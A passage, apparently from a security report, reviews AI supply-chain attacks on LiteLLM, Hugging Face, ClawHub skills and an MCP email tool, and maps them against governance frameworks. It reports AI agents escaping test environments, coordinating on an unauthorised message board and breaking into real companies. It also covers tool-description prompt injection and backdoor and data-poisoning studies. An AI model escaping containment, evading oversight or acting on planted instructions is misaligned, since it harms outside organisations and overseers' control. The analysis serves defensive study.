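LiteLLM published an explanation on 21 October, within hours of the new attack, and much of the press coverage relies on it. Help Net Security and the German trade article *LiteLLM* (IT-Administrator) report that the attacker probably took GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal gateway that was open to the internet, and that the coding assistant Claude Code had sometimes placed such tokens in the logged text. LiteLLM withdrew this explanation two days later. Jensen and Wang (2026) give a different origin in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, which they call the canonical account.

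The incident began on 27 May, when somebody at the company committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they did not revoke the master key. People who know an overwritten commit's identifier can often still open it on GitHub.

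The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could submit code. LiteLLM used a token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, which carried all of that person's rights. It could have given the platform its own account with narrow permissions. Jensen and Wang describe the platform as experimental. Dholakia and Jaffer had called it "our biggest bet yet" in *May Townhall Updates*.

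On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. GitHub normally asks people to confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but it exempts tokens of this kind. The attacker then had owner-level access to every repository.

Over the following days the attacker added code to branches of internal repositories. The code ran automatically and sent out whatever secrets the build system made available, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into other internal systems and searched them mainly for AI provider keys.

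Next, the attacker tried to change the release repository so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. The repository's approval rules blocked the change. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off and pushed the change.

Until earlier that week, a release had needed approval from the office device. The company then let any two engineers start and approve a release because it wanted to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen account and approved it with another. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

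The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. It then built, signed and published version 1.107.0 as it would any other release.

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) lists cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI provider keys among the malware's targets. The malware also took saved browser logins and the login files of coding assistants. As in the second March package, the code ran whenever Python started, which Singh (2026) independently confirms in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. Even running pip, Python's standard installer, to look for the bad version would set off the malware.

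The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to about 13:20 UTC, and the container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Several security firms spotted the attack within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. Customers of the company's private registry were unaffected.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, using public PyPI statistics. Socket puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, so there would have been roughly 230,000 downloads while the malicious version was available. On these rough figures, about four in five downloads were of other versions, presumably largely because users had pinned an older one. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, however, since one build server can fetch the same package many times a day.

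### Which control would have broken each step

The table lists the steps of the attacks. "In place" refers to the organisation that would have had to apply the control, which is LiteLLM unless the row names another.

| Attack step | Control that would have broken it | Which framework asks for it, and how specifically | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March:** attackers move Trivy's tags to a malicious release | Aqua replaces every credential after a break-in | SP 800-53 (IA-5): change credentials after events that the organisation defines. ISO/IEC 27001: a process for managing credentials | Apparently only in part |
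| LiteLLM's pipeline installs the newest Trivy | Pin the scanner by hash | OWASP and ISO/IEC 27002 recommend hash checks; no governance standard or law requires them | No |
| The scanner reads the PyPI token | Separate scanning from publishing; keep no permanent tokens | SP 800-53 (AC-6) and ISO/IEC 27001: limit access, in general words | No |
| Attackers upload packages built elsewhere | Trusted publishing with old tokens deleted; users check provenance | SLSA: specific about provenance, but voluntary. No governance text names trusted publishing | No |
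| Users' machines install the newest LiteLLM | Users pin LiteLLM by hash | As for the scanner | Only where users had pinned it |
| **October:** a master key leaks and stays valid | Revoke the key at once | SP 800-53 (IA-5) and ISO/IEC 27001, as for Aqua | No; staff listed the key but did not revoke it |
| The agent platform gives up an owner's token | Give the platform its own account with narrow permissions | ETSI EN 304 223: only the permissions an AI system needs on other systems, which an assessor can test | No |
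| Code on internal branches collects engineers' tokens | Keep secrets away from code that nobody has reviewed | General wording on access only | No |
| The owner's token switches off the release repository's rules | Require a second person to change the rules | SP 800-53 (CM-5, enhancement 4): specific, but in none of NIST's baselines | No; an owner could override the rules alone |
| Stolen accounts start and approve the release | Approval from the device-locked account | SOC 2 criteria: approve changes, by whatever method the company chooses | Until earlier that week |
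| The pipeline builds from a lookalike repository | Refuse any source except the approved one; users compare the recorded source | SLSA: specific, but voluntary | The container image recorded the wrong source, but nothing stopped the build |

Most of the controls missing in the March compromise were technical, and the governance texts do not name them. LiteLLM could have met ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 or the SOC 2 criteria with an unpinned scanner in its pipeline. It is fair to blame the frameworks for a missing requirement in this case, although ISO/IEC 27002 does suggest hash checks and a careful auditor might have raised them.

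The October attack depended on much older kinds of security failure. Replacing leaked credentials and limiting account rights are basic security practice, and the main security standards all cover them in some form. ETSI's provision closely matches the case of the agent platform's owner token. To find the problem, an assessor would only have had to check which account the platform used. LiteLLM was not obliged to follow the ETSI standard, but it had announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report on 8 September, while the leaked key was still valid.

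The master key illustrates the sufficiency test. Security frameworks require organisations to manage credentials, and that requirement can be precise enough to test, since anyone can try a key to see whether it still works. Revoking this key in May would have blocked the route the attacker took. The failure was on the third question, because nobody checked in operation that the staff had revoked the key as they had decided to. An audit that samples a few credentials once a year could easily miss one forgotten key. A short program that tries every key on the revocation list each night would have found it by the next morning, but SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 both leave such details to the organisation.

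The relaxed approval rule is harder for an audit to catch. A company may have good commercial reasons to change its release rules for a few days, and an auditor who later sampled that week's releases would find that two engineers had approved each one, as the temporary rule required.

### One account against several controls

In its first account, on the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls to be successful". The later report undermines this, because Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the approval rule. They think the attacker used several accounts to be less conspicuous in the audit logs.

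The controls were therefore not independent, because one GitHub owner could change the branch protection, the approval rule and the release workflow. Trusted publishing depended on them too, because PyPI accepts whatever comes from the registered workflow. Keeping the device-locked approval that week would have forced the attacker to make another visible change, which might have raised an alarm but would probably not have prevented the release.

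The table's six rows for October therefore don't represent equally valuable chances for LiteLLM to stop the attacker. Revoking the master key or giving the platform a restricted account would have kept the attacker from getting the owner's rights by this route. After 10 October, the remaining safeguards on GitHub could only slow the attacker down or make the intrusion easier to notice. Because the attacker was in the company's systems for eleven days, making the intrusion easier to notice would have helped if someone had been monitoring for it.

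LiteLLM's March changes worked against the methods used in March. In October there was no permanent PyPI token to steal from a scanner, so the attacker had to take over the official pipeline, which took longer and left more traces. However, the malicious package customers got looked more trustworthy than the one in March, because it came from the right workflow and the container images carried the project's signature.

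### How much weight two incidents can bear

The October compromise shows that a signed release from a project's official pipeline can be unsafe, even when the project has adopted trusted publishing, isolated builds and image signing. The March compromise shows that adding a security scanner can increase risk.

The two LiteLLM compromises cannot show how often such attacks succeed. LiteLLM is discussed here because attackers succeeded there, while other projects with the same controls may have kept attackers out, and blocked attempts seldom lead to public reports. LiteLLM's own changes may have stopped several attempts between March and October. Measuring how much trusted publishing reduces the risk would require comparing many projects with and without it, including those that had no incidents. LiteLLM also had a SOC 2 report when the October attack took place, but without knowing how uncertified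 gateways fared, nobody can tell whether certification helped, did nothing or made people careless.

LiteLLM is also an unusual target because it holds valuable keys, has a huge number of users and releases new versions very often. Conclusions about its release process may not apply to a small package whose only maintainer has no one else to approve changes.

Outside firms examined the malicious packages, so their contents are well established, and the publication times are known to within a few minutes. The details about the master key, the owner's token and the relaxed rule come only from LiteLLM, which has an interest in how people see the attack but little reason to invent such embarrassing details. The company's first explanation lasted only two days, and the attacker deleted logs, which makes any reconstruction less certain. Boost Security, one of the firms that independently investigated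 the March compromise, noted that no single team had the full picture.

Both attacks hit AI companies through ordinary software, without using poisoned weights, malicious model files or deceptive tool descriptions. Apart from the choice of target and the theft of model keys, either could have happened to a popular package with no connection to AI.

### Could a user have caught the October release?

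LiteLLM's instructions for verifying its container images were to check the signature against the project's public key. That check would have passed in October, because the real pipeline signed the image. The hash of a downloaded file would also have matched the one on the registry, because the registry had the attacker's file.

Checking the source repository might have caught the attack. According to Help Net Security, the container image's build records gave Berri-AI/litellm as the source. Those records were available to every user when they downloaded the image. If the retailer had used a program to reject any image whose recorded source was not BerriAI/litellm, the program would have blocked the release before the gateway started.

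The check would have taken some preparation, however. A person could easily overlook a hyphen in the record, so the comparison has to be exact and automatic. The retailer would have needed to take the expected name from an earlier, genuine release or from the project's documentation, not from the new image. It would also have needed to confirm that LiteLLM's genuine images recorded their source consistently, because people soon switch off a check that fails on good releases.

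A retailer that installed the PyPI package may have had no source record to compare. Help Net Security mentions the wrong source only for the container image, and LiteLLM had listed provenance attestations as future work in the spring. The retailer could instead have compared the package's contents with the public source code. IT-Administrator reports that the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, and TecnoAndroid reports that the attacker added three files to the installation package. An unexplained startup file would have stood out. LiteLLM made the same kind of comparison for its older releases after the March attack, but few users would do it for every update of every dependency.

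The check also relied on the attacker being careless or indifferent, because the attacker controlled the release workflow and could perhaps have made it record the genuine repository name. SLSA's Build Level 3 is meant to prevent this kind of forgery, but build services commonly record the repository that contains the workflow. As part of the March improvements, LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a separate repository from its code, so such a record could name the genuine release repository and omit the lookalike. The code's origin would then appear, if at all, among the build's dependencies, which SLSA requires only on a best-effort basis. A user would have to check that field too, and reject releases where it is empty.

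After the attack, LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and, since version 1.111.0-dev.3 in November, has signed with short-lived certificates, as it announced on 15 November. It no longer has a permanent signing key that a thief could copy. Short-lived certificates typically identify the workflow that made the signature, but in the October attack that was the company's own workflow. The company also published a list of planned changes on 30 October and announced a review by the security firm Trail of Bits on 23 November, with fixes to follow.

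Delaying installation would have been a simpler defence for the retailer than any of these comparisons. PyPI removed the malicious packages from circulation within about 45 minutes in March and within two hours in October, so a rule that servers install only versions at least a day old would have avoided both. The rule would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless somebody made an exception. It does not necessarily depend on other people installing the package first and being harmed, because in October security firms raised the alarm within minutes of publication, too quickly to have relied on reports from victims. None of the governance standards or laws includes such a rule.

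## Incident reports: malicious models, agent tools and AI attackers

Unlike the LiteLLM attackers, others have used routes that ordinary software does not offer, such as downloadable models and the plain-language instructions that agents read. In July 2026, some of the attackers were AI agents. Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe, so their damage estimates need more caution than their dates and file counts, which are usually easy to check.

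### Models that run code when they load

Some model file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model in the computer's memory, as well as data. The best known is pickle, which comes with Python and which many machine-learning teams use to save models. Python carries out a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, and an instruction can call other functions on the machine. An attacker can therefore add a call that runs as soon as the furniture retailer's server loads the model, before any customer has typed a question.

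Hugging Face warns users about pickle files but still accepts them, and it scans uploads for dangerous content. In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security firm, found two models on the site that the scanner had not marked as unsafe. Loading either one opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved its scanner. The firm reported no victims and thought the models looked like a trial of the method, since they did not imitate anything popular.

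Security researchers may have made some of the other malicious models. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about 100 models that ran code on any machine that loaded them, according to an opinion article in Business Today. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about a fifth of one batch of flagged models could give an outsider remote access, but many models in the batch seemed to come from a South Korean research network and may have been tests.

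A case from May 2026 was plainly criminal. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its description matched the original's almost word for word, but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, login tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

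The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated these numbers, so the true number of victims is unknown. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the model, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Choosing the most popular download would not have protected a developer from this attack. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical script and names resembling those of well-known models.

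A file format that stores only numbers would have blocked the January 2025 models, but it would not have helped people who ran the fake's script themselves. They needed to check who had published the model, or to have a rule against running downloaded scripts on a machine that holds passwords. Even the safer formats depend on the software that reads them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported vulnerabilities in model-loading libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and others, which have since released fixes.

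Several framework clauses address malicious model files, some better than others. The SOC 2 criterion on malicious software covers a file that runs harmful code, however it is labelled. SR-11 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, on counterfeit components, fits the fake OpenAI model well if the agency treats models as components. The AI Act's wording on model poisoning fits poorly because the harm came from a script, not the weights.

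### Abandoned publisher names

Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's name and the model's name. If the retailer's chatbot loads a model from a small company that later closes its account, Hugging Face lets anyone register the company's old name and upload a different model at the same address. The next time the retailer's servers fetch the model from that address, they get the new one.

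The company might instead have transferred the model to a new owner before closing its account. Hugging Face would then redirect requests from the old address to the new one, and the chatbot would keep working. The redirection ends when somebody registers the old name and recreates the model there, and the retailer would notice neither this change nor the transfer.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. They registered abandoned names that the platforms still listed and uploaded models containing their own code. When the platforms deployed the models, the researchers got access to the machines that ran them. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some well known, that referred to models under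 names anyone could claim.

This was a demonstration, and Saraf and Balassiano report no criminal use of the method. They told Google about it in February 2025, and Google now checks its catalogue daily for models whose publisher has disappeared. When they published in September 2025, they considered the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

The missing control was pinning, where a developer specifies the exact revision of a model to download. The download would then fail instead of delivering the newcomer's version. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a copy of important models in the organisation's own storage.

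The supplier clauses in the governance standards fit this case poorly, because they are written for suppliers that remain the same organisation. If the retailer had assessed the small company in 2024, its records would be in order but would not cover the stranger who now has the name. If the retailer had fetched the model through Google's catalogue, its supplier review would cover Google but might omit the publisher. SP 800-53's CM-14, which blocks components without an approved signature, would fit much better, but none of NIST's baselines include it.

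### Skills from an open marketplace

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Publishers could list skills there without formal review or a signature, and a skill runs with all the agent's permissions on the computer (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*).

On 1 February 2026 the security firm Koi discovered a large group of malicious skills there, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, named after the campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords from Macs. The skills had useful-sounding names, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker and a tool for summarising YouTube videos.

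Koi found the campaign soon after it began in late January, but the problem continued after the discovery. Bhardwaj reports that Koi's count of malicious skills reached 824 by mid-February, when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and that Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages over the marketplace's history. None of these figures measures how many people installed the skills.

The share of malicious skills depends heavily on where and when researchers look. On ClawHub, it was 12% in Koi's first count and about 8% in mid-February. Unit 42 cites a figure of about 17% from the security company Bitdefender for the platform's first weeks. A scan that Bhardwaj cites covered 98,380 skills on several platforms and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. ClawHub therefore had an unusually high share of malicious skills at the start of 2026, and its figures are a poor guide to the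 risk in a marketplace with review.

ClawHub did not review skills before publication or limit what they could do once installed. A user's organisation could have compensated by allowing only approved skills. NIST's SP 800-53 includes a control of this kind in its moderate and high baselines (CM-7, enhancement 5), which allows only programs on an approved list to run. The wording fits a tool that comes with its own program. It fits a skill less well, because a skill may be only text, and the agent that acts on the text is already on the approved list.

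### Why a description is an attack path

The software that runs an agent puts its tools' descriptions in the same text input as the developer's instructions and the customer's message, and the model cannot reliably identify which sentences it should follow.

Suppose the description of the retailer's order-lookup tool ended with a request for the customer's home address "to improve results". The model might well supply it, and the tool's maker would then receive the address of every customer who asked about an order. This would not require a break-in, because the retailer had already given the chatbot access to the data.

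Unit 42 makes the same point about skills, which can misuse an agent's files, command line and stored credentials "without requiring a conventional exploit". An ordinary program's documentation can mislead a person, but the program does not act on it, whereas an agent acts on the documentation it reads, often with no person reading along.

The standards for connecting tools give limited help. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool declares what inputs it takes and what outputs it returns, but not what it needs permission to do. Bhardwaj gives the example of a server that claims to search files but could also run any command on the machine. He proposes that each skill declare its permissions so that software can enforce them. This would work well against a skill that tries to do something it hasn't declared, but less well in the sofa example, where the tool receives the address as an ordinary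 input.

The closest framework text is OWASP's advice to pin prompts and tools, which doesn't help if a tool's description was malicious from the start. ETSI's rule on minimal permissions would limit the damage. The SOC 2 criterion on malicious software clearly covers a tool's code, but an auditor might not count its English description as software.

The closest specific wording in Article 15 of the AI Act is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A lawyer could argue that a hostile description is such an input, though the drafters seem to have had specially altered images and similar inputs in mind. Bhardwaj also cites Article 17 as requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage supply-chain risk, but I think this overstates the article, which is about quality management. Its mention of "security-of-supply related measures" reads more like a duty to keep supplies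 available.

### A tool server that changed in an update

The postmark-mcp tool had an accurate description. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher had copied Postmark's open-source code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. Koi found that version 1.0.16 had one added line that secretly copied every outgoing email, which could include password resets and invoices, to an address the publisher controlled. The assistants could not detect the copying because the email was still sent as expected.

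Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that the publisher first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version two days later. Koi describes a much longer history, in which the tool worked perfectly for 15 versions and became trusted over months. On Cybersecurity Help's dates, the publisher was closer to an impostor who waited briefly than to a trusted developer who turned bad.

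Koi's estimate of the reach is also rough. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and counted each of those as a separate organisation, which gives 300. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, 3,000 to 15,000 would be stolen daily. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, and almost any package has some automated downloads.

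After Koi contacted the publisher, the publisher deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies that people had already installed continued to forward email. A rule against installing versions less than a day old would have avoided both LiteLLM releases, but it would probably not have been enough here.

Pinning to an earlier version would have kept out the extra line, but the retailer would still have been relying on an impostor. Checking whether the package came from Postmark would have been more useful. An assessor who knew the tool existed could ask for this check under the supplier controls of ISO/IEC 27001 or the SOC 2 criteria. Koi argues that such tools usually appear in no inventory and go through no supplier review, because developers install them on their own initiative. Koi sells a product that addresses this problem, but Salahuddin and colleagues' ratings on shadow AI support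 its claim.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a system of autonomous AI agents broke into the company that month through a malicious dataset, which made one of its data-processing machines run code. Over a weekend the agents collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials.

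Hugging Face did not initially know whose agents had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises an independent review that the research institute METR published later that summer. According to the review, roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, rather than the one or two agents suggested by earlier accounts. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

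Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and it found its published packages and container images clean. If the agents had replaced a popular model, customers would have downloaded the replacement from the genuine registry under the genuine name. Customers who verified the model maker's signature could have detected the replacement themselves, but everyone else had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

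Controls were missing at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face had allowed uploaded datasets to run code on its machines, which it has since stopped. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also describes significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and says it is unresolved which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

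While responding to the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models. They refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. No framework accounted for such refusals, and an organisation that followed GOVERN 6 in NIST's framework would have had the same problem if its contingency plan relied on a hosted model.

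### A malicious package from an Anthropic test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, describes this as the models breaking out, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording.

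In one incident, a model built a malicious Python package and published it on PyPI. Willison (2026) reports that automated scanners got it removed after an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to scan them for malware, and the package sent some of that company's credentials to the model. AI Incident Database's *Anthropic Research Model Reportedly Scanned 9,000 Targets and Compromised Real Company's Application* (2026) collects press coverage of the same disclosure.

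The controls that would have protected the 15 victims are unrelated to AI. Waiting a day before installing new packages would have been enough for ordinary users. The security company's business required it to install them immediately, so it needed to do so on machines without useful credentials. Its security check gave the attackers access, as the poisoned scanner did in the first LiteLLM attack.

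The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. Even at this low rate, a company that runs tests on this scale can expect a few such events. The firm is right that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. But both came from companies investigating themselves, and other developers may have had similar incidents without looking for them.

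### Clauses for an AI attacker

The frameworks' clauses on malware, credentials and monitoring apply to the victim whether a person or a program carried out the attack. An AI attacker mainly makes response time more important, since a control that a person reviews on Monday morning is of little use against thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The governance texts rarely set a response time that an assessor could test.

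The frameworks' wording is often a poor match for the company whose AI system carried out the attack. Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but here the intruder was the provider's own system. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for monitoring an AI system's behaviour "when in production" (MEASURE 2.4), but these models were being tested. MANAGE 2.4 fits much better. It calls for mechanisms to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, though it doesn't specify how quickly those mechanisms must work.

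The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest. It names loss of control over a model and cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must assess, and it sets a five-day deadline, which an assessor can check, for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. However, the Act's duties cover models on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to an unreleased model that causes harm during testing. The Code also applies to the company that develops the model and does not protect the retailer from the package that the model publishes.

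### Poisoned models in the wild

All the attacks above used code, instructions or stolen credentials. There are hardly any well-documented public cases in which an attacker poisoned the training of a widely used model and harmed its users. Such attacks may be rare, or people may seldom detect them.

There is a good economic argument that data poisoning is rare. The criminals behind the fake Privacy Filter could collect passwords on the first day. A poisoner has to plant data, wait for somebody to train on it, hope the effect survives further training, and then find a victim whose use of the model lets the poisoner make money. A thief with easier options would normally take them. The argument is weaker for a state or a saboteur, who may be willing to wait and may not need money.

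Poor detection is also plausible. Researchers and victims discovered the cases in this section by noticing network connections, unexpected files, copied emails or suspicious account names, and a backdoor in a model's weights need not leave such traces. Even when someone triggers the backdoor, the result may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. The Business Today article adds that when several components of a system change within the same fortnight, operators have no measurement showing which one made the answers worse.

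The LAION-5B accident gives some idea of how long bad data can go unnoticed. LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images released in 2022, helped to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stanford Internet Observatory did not identify the more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in it until December 2023, and nobody had needed to hide them from the developers. According to Business Today, the recommended withdrawal of models derived from the dataset could not be automated because no software connected them to it.

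The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers had poisoned ten widely used models. If defenders notice one poisoned model in fifty, the chance that nobody would have noticed any of the ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. If defenders notice half, that chance falls to about one in a thousand. The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the detection rate, which nobody has measured in the field.

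Article 15 of the AI Act is therefore most explicit about poisoning, the least documented kind of attack. Its drafters may have been wise to plan for attacks that are hard to see, but a provider that based its technical file on the threats the article names could cover poisoning carefully and give very little attention to the skills, tool servers and lookalike models that criminals are known to use.

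## Laboratory tests of whether the controls work

Laboratory researchers plant the poison themselves, so they can measure the detection rates that field data lack. Their experiments help answer the fourth question of the sufficiency test for three controls that the frameworks mostly describe in general terms: reviewing training data, evaluating models before use, and scanning downloaded files.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

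Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, they use a smaller set of chosen examples to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The furniture retailer's own fine-tuning comes after that. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data without breaking into any system.

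Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. Bigger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

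The researchers tested a simple backdoor that was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

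The share of the data that 250 documents represent depends on the size of the model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The standard training runs used 20 tokens per parameter:

- The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, so the poison was 0.0035% of its data, or one token in about 29,000.
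- The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison was 0.00016% of its data, or one token in about 620,000.

If the attack had depended on the share of training data that was poisoned, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the larger model as 250 had on the smaller one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The attacker needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

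The result has important limits. Gibberish output is a nuisance, but it does not help an attacker steal anything. The experiments did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in the language-switching test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also notes that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer.

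### What data-quality rules can catch

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A provider might show this with statistics about the dataset and a review of a sample, but neither is likely to reveal 250 poisoned documents. If an ordinary document has about 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's data would contain some 260 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one, and would have to read roughly 720,000 to have a 50% chance. Statistics on topics or languages would barely change, because only about one document in a million is poisoned.

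Automatic filters check every document, so they don't rely on a sample that happens to include a poisoned one. In the 250-document study, the researchers put their documents straight into the training data, but a filter might well have caught the gibberish in them. Filters are less likely to catch poison that looks like ordinary text.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters could catch poisoned fine-tuning data. The poisoned examples looked harmless but made a model favour a chosen country, religion or politician. In an initial check against an older attack that inserts an odd word, a word-frequency filter and a filter that used a language model as a judge both caught 100% of the poisoned examples. On the new attack, no version of either filter caught more than 6%. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset, so they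 did no better than chance.

Even when the researchers told the judge how the attack worked and whom it was meant to promote, it caught only between 1.4% and 5.8%. After the informed judge had cleaned the data, GPT-4.1 named the attacker's preferred religion as its favourite 66% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers removed examples at random. Having another model rewrite every example worked better, but the figure was still 44%. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would have done better.

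This attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples, the opposite of the earlier finding. It worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. This may be because a model can probably memorise a link between a trigger and a response from a few examples, while a general preference has to outweigh everything else in the data.

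A laboratory that mixes data from hundreds of sources has some protection against an attack that depends on poisoning a large enough share of the training data. The retailer has much less, because its customer-service dialogues came as a single public dataset, and a malicious publisher could poison every example. "Representative" data would not protect the retailer, since poisoned dialogues could still represent its customers well.

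Chatbots can also take in poisoned documents after training, when they look up information to answer a question. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a test of a detector for such documents. With five documents per question, the detector caught 88% of the poisoned ones with a false-alarm rate of 13%. With ten documents it caught 99%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 58%. It also took about ten seconds per question, which is a long time for a customer to wait.

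### Backdoors that make an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the post-training that the 2025 study left out. Two of the 2025 authors also worked on this study, so it continues their earlier work and is not an independent check. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker-controlled script when it met the trigger.

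One kind of trigger tested was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text already on the target's machines, such as a folder name that includes the company's name.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with ordinary text as the trigger | Success with a planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
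| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these percentages, an attack counts as successful if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. The chance on a single try is much lower, and 92.7% is consistent with as little as 8% per try. Measuring success over 32 tries is still reasonable, because an agent in daily use may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

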